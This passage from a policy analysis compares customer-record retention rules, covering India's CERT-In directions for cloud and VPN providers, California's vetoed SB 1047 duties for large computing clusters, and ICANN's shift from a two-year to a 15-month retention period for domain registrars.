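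If the thief closed an account with an Indian provider on 20 March 2027, the provider would have to keep that day's logs until 16 September 2027 and the customer details until 20 March 2032. For most of the five years, the only log-in the provider would clearly have to keep on record is the one from registration. The words "being used by" in the IP address field might also cover later log-in addresses, but CERT-In has not explained them. The record of a mistake, such as signing in once from home, could therefore disappear after six months. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that kept the full log would have it for at least two years after the account closed.

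The log rule also applies to victims, which could be its most useful feature, since investigators often need a victim's logs to find the provider. With 180 days of logs, a victim could still see how a typical espionage intrusion began, but the logs would not go back to the start of one as long as the average BRICKSTORM case.

The directions require companies to keep the logs within Indian jurisdiction. One answer in CERT-In's FAQ allows storage abroad if the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time, but the next tells providers with users in India to maintain logs in Indian jurisdiction. The law firm Linklaters called the FAQ unclear on this point. Since the FAQ states that it is not a legal document, a cautious company would keep a copy of the logs in India.

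### Foreign providers and resellers

The directions do not mention foreign companies. Asked in its FAQ whether they cover foreign firms with Indian customers, CERT-In replied that they apply to "any entity whatsoever" in matters of cyber incidents. That leaves some doubt about whether foreign firms must keep customer details, because that duty applies whether or not there has been an incident. The agency also expects providers with users in India but no office there to name a contact person.

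The government was clearer when it replied to an information request from Entrackr, an Indian business news site, that the directions apply to any VPN provider "offering services to the users in India". On that view, the Ohio company would have to follow paragraph (v) for a customer in Pune. If that customer left on 20 March 2027, the 2024 proposal would let the company delete the file after 20 March 2029, but India would require it to keep most of the same details until 20 March 2032. The two rules don't conflict, because the American period is only a minimum. For these customers, the US choice between two and five years might make little difference.

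The Indian rule also treats resellers more simply. It has no separate category for them, and a firm that rents out virtual servers is a provider whether or not it owns the hardware, so each company in a chain would apparently have to keep its own customer file for five years. But Indian officials would have little power to enforce the rule against the Warsaw firm if it had customers in India and no staff or servers there. The 2024 proposal would at least let BIS put pressure on the firm through its American supplier.

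The FAQ also includes a question about companies whose logs contain data protected by the GDPR. CERT-In answered only that existing confidentiality requirements had not changed, so it did not tell European providers whether they could lawfully keep the data for that long.

### Penalties for failing to comply

Under section 70B(7) of India's Information Technology Act, a company or person that doesn't follow the directions faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum fine was originally one lakh (100,000) rupees, or about $1,300 in 2022, a negligible amount for a large cloud company.

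India raised the maximum fine to one crore (10 million) rupees, then about $120,000, from 30 November 2023, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's memorandum *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). The same reform replaced prison terms with financial penalties for several other offences, but kept the one-year prison term for disobeying CERT-In. For example, online intermediaries that knowingly failed to keep records required under a different section of the act had faced up to three years in prison, and now face a penalty of up to 25 lakh (2.5 million) rupees.

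In the FAQ, the agency promised to use these powers reasonably and when non-compliance was deliberate. It also said it would request information case by case, in response to incidents, rather than continuously.

### The postponed start and the departure of VPN servers

The directions were due to take effect on 27 June 2022, 60 days after CERT-In issued them. That day, the agency's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) moved the date to 25 September for micro, small and medium-sized businesses. Larger cloud and VPN providers got the extra time only for validated names, addresses and contact numbers. Starting on 27 June, they had to keep the other details, such as the dates of hire and allotted IP addresses.

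VPN companies reacted most strongly, since many of them promise not to keep records of their customers. Tech.co reported that a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, told businesses they were "free to leave India" if they would not comply. Entrackr found that ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN had removed their servers from India, and that the company behind Proton Mail announced in September 2022 that it would do the same. The companies kept their Indian customers, who could still connect through servers in other countries.

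Some of the cost therefore fell on Indian businesses that had hosted the servers. A director of Web Werks, an Indian data center company, told Entrackr that data centers would lose business if VPN companies closed their servers. Entrackr believed Web Werks had lost some itself, because Web Werks had a network connection with a company that appeared to supply NordVPN's Indian servers, but Entrackr gave no figure.

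The withdrawals may also have left Indian investigators worse off. If an attacker used a VPN server in Mumbai, the police could at least visit the data center. Once the company had moved its servers abroad, the police would need foreign help to reach it, and it might have no records anyway.

### The court challenge

SnTHostings, a small hosting company in Pune that also sells VPN services and virtual servers, asked the Delhi High Court in September 2022 to strike down parts of the directions, including the requirements to keep logs for 180 days and customer records for five years. The court ordered CERT-In to respond, and the judge said the issue required consideration, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delhi HC issues notice in SnTHosting’s challenge to legality of CERT-In’s Directions*. The foundation, a digital rights group, helped the company with the case.

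SnTHostings's three main arguments were that CERT-In had exceeded its powers, that the rules violated customers' privacy, and that they unreasonably restricted the company's right to do business. On the first, it argued that the statute does not let CERT-In make a company collect information it would not otherwise have. Section 2703 in the United States has the same limit. The Indian statute lets CERT-In "call for information and give direction", and the strength of the argument depends on how much "give direction" allows.

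On privacy, SnTHostings cited an Indian Supreme Court judgment that struck down a requirement to link every bank account to Aadhaar, the national identity number. The court had objected that the requirement treated every resident as a suspect. The company also cited a letter in which technology companies, including Microsoft and Adobe, warned that attackers might target the stored logs.

The government replied in December 2022 that catching cybercriminals would be "next to impossible" without suitable safeguards. MediaNama's *Indian government staunchly defends its rules for VPN providers in Delhi HC* (2022) quotes the government's argument that only "unscrupulous elements" would hesitate to give basic identity information. That is a weak answer to the privacy objection, since honest customers may worry about data breaches or misuse by officials. It also does not address the five-year period,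 which someone could oppose while accepting that providers should know their customers.

No ruling in the case appears to be public as of December 2026, and the directions remain in force.

### Little sign of enforcement

There also appears to be no public record of anyone being prosecuted or fined for failing to keep customer details. CERT-In does not seem to have published any case in which a file kept under the directions identified an attacker, or any count of its requests to cloud providers. Agencies rarely publicise such requests, so CERT-In may well have made some.

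India has acted against VPN apps, but apparently not under its five-year rule. Between 29 April and 15 May 2025, during tensions with Pakistan, the government ordered Google to remove more than 3,000 apps from its store, some of them VPNs. Panchutantra (2025), in *MeitY directs Google to remove over 3,000 apps, citing India-Pakistan tensions*, reported that the orders came under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows the government to block content and does not cover keeping customer records.

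VPNs that left India in 2022 are still easy to get there. When India blocked the messaging app Telegram for a week in June 2026, daily downloads of major VPN apps rose from a recent average of 139,000 to 208,000. According to TechCrunch's *Telegram ban in India sparks a rush to VPNs, rival apps* (2026), downloads of Proton VPN more than doubled in Apple's Indian store. The government considers that its 2022 directions apply to any VPN with Indian users, but four years later it had evidently not used them to shut Proton VPN out of the Indian market.

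### California's rule for the largest computing customers

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, was meant to prevent advanced AI models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Most of its duties applied to developers of such models, but those in section 22604 applied to operators of large computing clusters. In a June 2024 analysis, a California State Assembly committee described the operators' duties as "know your customer" requirements.

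Under California's bill, a cluster counted if its machines shared a fast network and could together perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The bill did not specify the precision of those operations. Reaching the threshold would take about 101,000 Nvidia H100s if 16-bit operations were counted, or about 50,500 if 8-bit operations were, because the chip performs those twice as fast. Even the lower number is more than 60 times the 758 H100s that pass the threshold in the 2026 export rule.

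#### Which customers triggered the duties

Most customers of such a cluster would not have had to give any details, because the duties would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". The bill initially defined this as a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

A customer who rented 10,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their maximum speed, a plausible rate for training, would need about 292 days, or 70 million chip-hours, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $140 million, so the resulting model would be covered. At $1.40, it would cost about $98 million, and the model would not be covered. The bill required operators to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model, so they would have had to make this estimate in advance. The bill set no time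 limit on the training, so it is unclear how an operator should have treated a customer who could reach the threshold only after several years.

The definition also included models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A customer adapting someone else's model could therefore have triggered the duties with less than a third of the computing power at which they applied to a new model.

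#### The information to collect

The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity and business purpose, the means and source of payment, and the email address and telephone details used to verify the identity. The bill described the payment information in much the same words as Trump's 2021 order, listing card and account numbers, transaction identifiers and virtual currency wallets. The operator would also have had to keep the IP addresses the customer used for access or administration, with the date and time of each visit.

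If a customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator would have had to validate the customer's details and reassess their plans each time. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's computing promptly. To limit the personal data collected, it could have asked a corporate customer for company contact details instead of a named employee's. The bill did not distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

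#### The records covered by the seven years

The seven-year period would have applied to "appropriate records of actions taken under this section", including the operator's policies and procedures. The operator would have had to give these records to California's Attorney General on request. They are mainly evidence of the operator's own compliance, such as a note that it asked about a customer's plans on a certain day or the written procedure its staff followed.

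It is less clear whether SB 1047 also required operators to keep a customer's card number or telephone number for seven years. An operator could argue that these are details about the customer, not records of the operator's actions. The Attorney General could reply that an operator can hardly prove it identified a customer after deleting the customer's identity. A separate clause required operators to retain IP addresses but did not say for how long. A careful operator would have kept everything for seven years, but calling SB 1047 a seven-year rule for customer files overstates what its text required.

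The bill did not set a trigger date either. It is most naturally read as starting the seven years when the operator made each record. An operator that checked a customer on 1 March 2026 could then delete the record after 1 March 2033, even if the customer was still using the cluster. The bill required developers to keep their safety protocols, test results and audit reports for as long as a model was available plus five years, so the drafters evidently knew how to tie a period to a later event but did not do so for cluster operators.

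The bill's findings warn about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but don't explain why records should last seven years.

### The veto and the law that replaced the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he mentioned providers of computing power when summarising the bill, but did not specifically object to their duties or to the seven-year period. His main objection was that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in risky settings.

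The first complaint indirectly affects the cluster rules because they relied on the same size threshold. But it concerns which customers to check, and a governor who thought the threshold was too high might have wanted more identity records.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. A California Legislature analysis shows that the bill also kept the plan for a public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers. It dropped the identity checks, IP address records and seven-year period for cluster operators, and no court or agency has ever had to interpret those requirements.

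### How the two rules compare

| | India's directions | SB 1047, section 22604 |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the records | Data centers and providers of virtual servers, cloud services and VPNs | Operators of very large computing clusters |
| Which customers | All | Those using enough computing to train a covered model |
| What the period covers | Seven kinds of customer details | Records of the operator's actions; customer details uncertain |
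| Trigger date | Cancellation or withdrawal of the registration | Not stated; probably when the operator made the record |
| Period | At least five years | Seven years |
| Reason for the length | None given | None given |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Never became law |

Of the two, only India's rule would cover a thief using a $40 server. California's bill is closer to the AI training reports in the 2024 proposal and to the export rule, which, like the bill, makes a company keep evidence of its own checks. BIS could not use the California bill as a precedent for keeping every foreign customer's identity file for seven years.

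### What India can show about a longer period

India's experience shows that some providers will move their servers rather than collect customer details. It does not show that they would have stayed if the rule had required two years of storage instead of five, because a company that promises to keep no records would break that promise by keeping them for even a day.

VPN companies are also a poor guide to the rest of the cloud industry, since many of their customers pay for privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still run cloud data centers in India, which suggests that large providers can operate under a five-year rule, at least in a market of that size and with little visible enforcement. Their continued presence doesn't show how many customers they lost, and small companies like SnTHostings may find the rule much harder to bear.

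The benefits are even harder to judge. India introduced three requirements at once: the customer records, the 180-day logs and a duty to report incidents within six hours. If investigations have improved since 2022, any of the three could be the cause. There is also no comparison group of Indian providers that had to keep files for only two years.

The rule is too new to test fully, because no provider has yet reached the end of the five years for any customer. If a customer left a large provider on 28 June 2022, just after the directions took effect, a two-year period would have ended on 28 June 2024, but the five-year period runs until 28 June 2027. The extra three years began to make a difference only in mid-2024, and so far only for customers who left early.

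CERT-In may already have useful evidence from those accounts. It could count its requests since June 2024 about customers who had left more than two years earlier, and report how many of the resulting files helped identify someone. Even a rough count would be better evidence for a longer retention period than BIS or CERT-In gave when they chose theirs.

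## How domain registrars' two-year period was shortened

Domain registrars, the companies that register names such as example.com for customers, once had a two-year retention period too. It took effect in January 2014, and European privacy authorities called it unlawful. Since August 2025, registrars have had to keep customers' registration details for at least 15 months.

Both periods come from ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), a California non-profit that coordinates domain names. Registrars in any country must sign its contract to be accredited to sell names with general endings such as .com.

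Registrars are a close precedent for cloud providers. Like cloud providers, they sell internet infrastructure online to customers in almost any country, often through resellers, and an attacker may need the product for only a few days. Investigators want both industries' records for the same reasons. The GRU officers and Yin registered domain names and rented servers.

The 2024 proposal nevertheless leaves domain registration out of its definition of IaaS, because a registrar supplies no computing resource. If the thief bought only a domain name from the Ohio company, the company would not have to keep an identity file under the proposal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), many commenters in the 2021 consultation wanted rules that would help American officials get data from registrars, which they said had become harder since the GDPR. BIS probably could not have included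 such rules, because the executive order behind the proposal covers only IaaS.

### The two periods in the 2013 contract

ICANN's 2009 contract required registrars to keep records for three years after a name was deleted or moved to another registrar. The 2013 contract required them to keep more kinds of data, but for less time. The longer of its two retention periods started when the registrar stopped managing the name, which the contract calls the end of its "sponsorship". ICANN's *Data Retention* (2019), an internal review, lists the data covered by each period.

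| Data | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, postal address, email address and telephone number | Two years after sponsorship ended |
| Administrative, technical and billing contacts | Two years after sponsorship ended |
| Entry in WHOIS, the public directory of domain names | Two years after sponsorship ended |
| Types of domain service bought | Two years after sponsorship ended |
| Card on file or other recurring payment details, if collected | Two years after sponsorship ended |
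| Means and source of payment for a transaction | 180 days after the interaction |
| Records of contact with the customer, including IP addresses | 180 days after the interaction |
| Dates and times of contacts and sessions, including the first registration | 180 days after the interaction |

Suppose a thief registered a name on 1 March 2015, paid for one year, and let the registrar delete it on 1 March 2016. The registrar had to keep the thief's name and address until 1 March 2018, but it could delete the record of the payment after 28 August 2015, six months before the registration ended. A careful thief would not leave a card on file for automatic renewals, but if a customer did, the registrar would have kept the card's details for the full two years.

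The registrars' contract set the shortest retention period for payment and log-in records, which were the most useful for identifying attackers in the public hacking cases. The 2024 proposal would require cloud providers to keep the whole customer file for the same two years, which would help investigators but reduce customers' privacy.

ICANN's reasons for keeping the data mostly concerned customers. ICANN (2019) gives the example of a registrar that charges a renewal fee by mistake after a domain name has moved to another registrar. Old records also help return a hijacked name to its owner, or clear someone whose identity a criminal used. In 2015, when the contract was two years old, ICANN published a fuller list, *Description of 2013 RAA Data Retention Specification*, which matched each kind of data to purposes such as billing disputes and card refunds.

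### Customers who bought through a reseller

ICANN handled resellers more simply than BIS proposes to. ICANN's draft *Data Retention Specification* (March 2013) called for the registrar to collect the customer's details and keep them "in its own electronic database". The final contract also required registrars to have their own database of the names they sponsored, and made them responsible for services their resellers provided.

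If the Warsaw firm had resold domain names instead of servers, the registrar would have had to hold the thief's details itself. If the registrar was American, American investigators could have obtained them without the Warsaw firm's help. The details might still have been false, and the registrar might have relied on the Warsaw firm to collect them.

The retention rule had a gap for privacy and proxy services, which put their own contact details in the directory in place of the customer's. The registrar had to keep the real customer's details if it or an affiliate ran the service. If an independent company ran it, the registrar might know only that company's name, much as the Ohio company knows only the Warsaw firm's.

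ICANN's current *Registration Data Policy* (2026) still requires the registrar to collect the customer's name, address, telephone number and email address. Recording which reseller made the sale is optional. Omitting the reseller could slow an investigation, because it may be the only company with the payment record.

Registrars must also deposit a copy of the customer's details with an independent company that ICANN has approved, though ICANN's policy doesn't specify how long that company must keep it. The 2024 proposal has no such arrangement for cloud resellers' files.

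### The European objections

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national privacy authorities, objected before ICANN had finished the contract. Its *Comments on the data protection impact* (2012) argued that a private company should not use a contract to make other companies keep data for the police. The Working Party said that if there was a pressing need for the data, governments should pass laws that met human rights standards. It added that keeping data was not lawful just because they could be useful to the police.

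The Working Party also found a contradiction in ICANN's plans. ICANN wanted registrars to recheck customers' contact details every year. The Working Party argued that if details needed checking that often, any kept for longer than a year would be largely out of date. This is a good argument about old telephone numbers, but not about records of payments or log-ins, which stay accurate.

ICANN added a procedure for waivers but left the two-year period in place. The Working Party wrote in its next letter, reproduced in *Article 29 Working Party To ICANN* (Neylon, 2013), that a very large number of registrars would hold card and communications data, some with weaker security than others. It concluded that the risk to customers from data breaches was out of proportion to the benefits.

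In January 2014 the Article 29 Working Party (2014) wrote that the contract did not specify a legitimate purpose for either period. The authorities of all 28 EU countries had confirmed that the letter reflected their law.

In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that had required telephone and internet companies to keep communications data for the police. The court accepted that such retention might be appropriate for investigating serious crime, but held that the directive was disproportionate. Nine days later Hustinx (2014), the European Data Protection Supervisor, cited the ruling in *ICANN's public consultation on 2013 RAA Data Retention Specification*. He told ICANN that registrars should keep data only as long as needed for the customer's contract or compatible purposes such as fighting registration fraud, and not for law enforcement or copyright enforcement.

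In a blog post, *Data Retention Requirements in the 2013 RAA*, ICANN defended both retention periods by noting that they were shorter than under earlier contracts. That is true but doesn't show that anyone needed the data for two years. According to its summary of the correspondence, *Article 29 WP Statement on the Data Protection Impact*, ICANN also replied that opinions differed on what counted as a legitimate purpose, and that it had taken the concerns of governments and police into account.

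One of these objections would not apply to the 2024 proposal, because a government, although not a European one, would impose the duty. The objection about purpose fits the proposal well, because BIS also relied on the needs of law enforcement.

### Thirty-five waivers

The Working Party wanted a single waiver to cover every registrar in the EU. ICANN instead considered each request separately, because national laws could add to the common European rules. A registrar had to show that the contract conflicted with its local law by supplying either a legal opinion or a ruling or written guidance from an authority.

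ICANN received 35 requests from registrars in ten EU countries between September 2013 and July 2016, and granted them all. The first came from Blacknight, the Irish company that Neylon founded.

| Country | Waivers | Change to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| France, Sweden, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Spain | 16 | Two years became one |
| Ireland | 3 | Two years became one; for two of the registrars, 180 days also became 90 |
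| Netherlands | 3 | No duty to keep certain log files and communications records |
| Germany, Poland | 13 | Different collection and retention duties for all the listed data, citing German law |

ICANN's waiver for Key-Systems, a German registrar, appears to have let the company delete data one year after its sponsorship of a domain ended. The waiver also refers to "blocked" data, which a company may store but not freely use.

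The first 13 requests took an average of 464 days, and the later 22 took an average of 62. One Austrian registrar applied in October 2013 and waited three years for an answer, longer than the two-year retention period itself. The delays mattered less because ICANN agreed not to enforce the disputed terms while it was negotiating in good faith with a registrar.

Registrars outside Europe could also get waivers. The domain industry news site Domain Incite reported that Moniker got one because its data were stored in Germany, although its parent group was based in Luxembourg. An American company in the same group also got one. If BIS added similar waivers to the cloud rule, it would have to decide whether a provider could qualify by moving its files to Germany.

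ICANN published its preliminary decisions for comment and received 15 comments on nine of them. No commenter objected to a waiver. Any investigators who considered the second year essential could have said so then, though they may not have been following ICANN's notices.

### Why the new minimum is 15 months

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. That July the European Data Protection Board, which had replaced the Working Party, told ICANN it had not yet shown why registrars must keep each kind of data for two years after a registration ended. ICANN gave the question to a policy team that included registrars, governments and business users.

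The team looked for the longest retention period anyone could justify, and found it in ICANN's procedure for transfer disputes. These arise when a domain name moves between registrars in breach of the rules, for example after a thief takes over the owner's account. A registrar has 12 months from the alleged breach to bring a claim, and whoever decides the case needs to know who held the name before the move.

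An early draft, ICANN's *Recommendation 11*, proposed keeping the data for one year, the same as the time limit for filing a claim. If the old registrar's retention period started the day a name moved, somebody could file a claim on the last permitted day just as the registrar deleted the evidence. The final recommendation was 15 months, plus three months for the registrar to delete the data. The extra time presumably gives a late claim a chance to reach the registrar.

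The policy in force since 21 August 2025 confirms the link between the retention period and transfer disputes. It requires registrars to keep the data "necessary for the purposes of the Transfer Dispute Resolution Policy" for at least 15 months. It leaves out the three months for deletion, but registrars can keep the data longer without ICANN's permission, although European law could prevent this. A shorter period may need a waiver.

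The 15 months start when the registrar's sponsorship ends or when the name passes to a new holder. If Ingrid Moe sold a domain name on 3 March 2030 and the buyer stayed with the same registrar, the registrar could apparently delete her details after 3 June 2031. The cloud proposal has no such starting point for people who leave, so her details could remain in Skarvik's file until 2039.

The new period covers only some of the data in the old contract. ICANN (2024) described the change as shortening the period for "Registration Data elements", which include names and contact details but not payments or log-ins. ICANN noted in its 2019 review that the 180-day period for payments and log-ins would stay in place. The old two-year period may still apply to a card on file, since the new policy doesn't mention cards.

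### What investigators lost

Police have complained mainly about losing access to registrars' data, not about how soon registrars delete it. Before May 2018, anyone could look up a customer's name and address in the WHOIS directory. Registrars now hide most personal details where privacy law requires it, and many hide them for other customers too.

An ICANN review team surveyed law enforcement officers in 2018 and received about 55 responses. Nearly all respondents said the directory had met their needs at least partly before the change, and about two-thirds said it no longer did. The sample was small and self-selected, and the survey, taken soon after the change, recorded officers' opinions rather than the outcomes of their cases. It also didn't measure how many investigations failed because a registrar had deleted its records, since the officers were describing details that registrars still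 had but no longer published.

Investigators such as the police can still ask for data that a registrar has kept only because of the 15-month rule, since ICANN's policy allows requests for purposes other than transfer disputes. The registrar must normally acknowledge a request within two business days and answer within another 30 days, but it can refuse if it explains why. In May 2026 ICANN added a 24-hour deadline for emergencies such as threats to life or critical infrastructure. This deadline will not apply until ICANN has a system for confirming that a request comes from the police or another competent authority.

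The shorter retention period could leave investigators with up to nine months less to obtain a thief's details. If a registrar deleted the thief's domain name on 20 March 2027, it would have to keep the details until 20 June 2028, instead of 20 March 2029 under the old contract. Investigators of a typical espionage intrusion would probably still obtain them in time, but those investigating one of the slowest intrusions might not.

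People sometimes need registration data years after a domain name is deleted or moved. ICANN staff reviewed a limited number of complaints about such names and found some that arrived two, five and nine years afterward. In every example, the registrar could still supply the data. ICANN did not use these cases to justify a longer period, and said its staff would work with whatever data were available.

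### How far the precedent applies to cloud files

The 15-month period has proved easier to defend than the two-year one. Privacy authorities in all 28 EU countries opposed two years, and ICANN exempted every registrar that applied for a waiver. The 15-month recommendation had the policy team's consensus, according to ICANN's *EPDP Team Final Report* (2019), and ICANN's board accepted it that May. A registrar can justify the period to a customer or regulator by citing a 12-month deadline and a margin for late claims.

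ICANN based the 15-month period on the deadline for contesting an unauthorised transfer, so it does not show that 15 months is long enough to catch criminals. That deadline is also a choice, and an older version of the dispute rules gave registrars only six months. The same reasoning would then have produced a much shorter retention period.

BIS couldn't simply copy ICANN's figure, since cloud customers have no equivalent of a transfer dispute. It could copy the method by measuring how late investigators' requests usually arrive and adding a margin. Some requests would still come too late under any period BIS chose, because a victim may discover a break-in at any time, whereas transfer disputes have a filing deadline.
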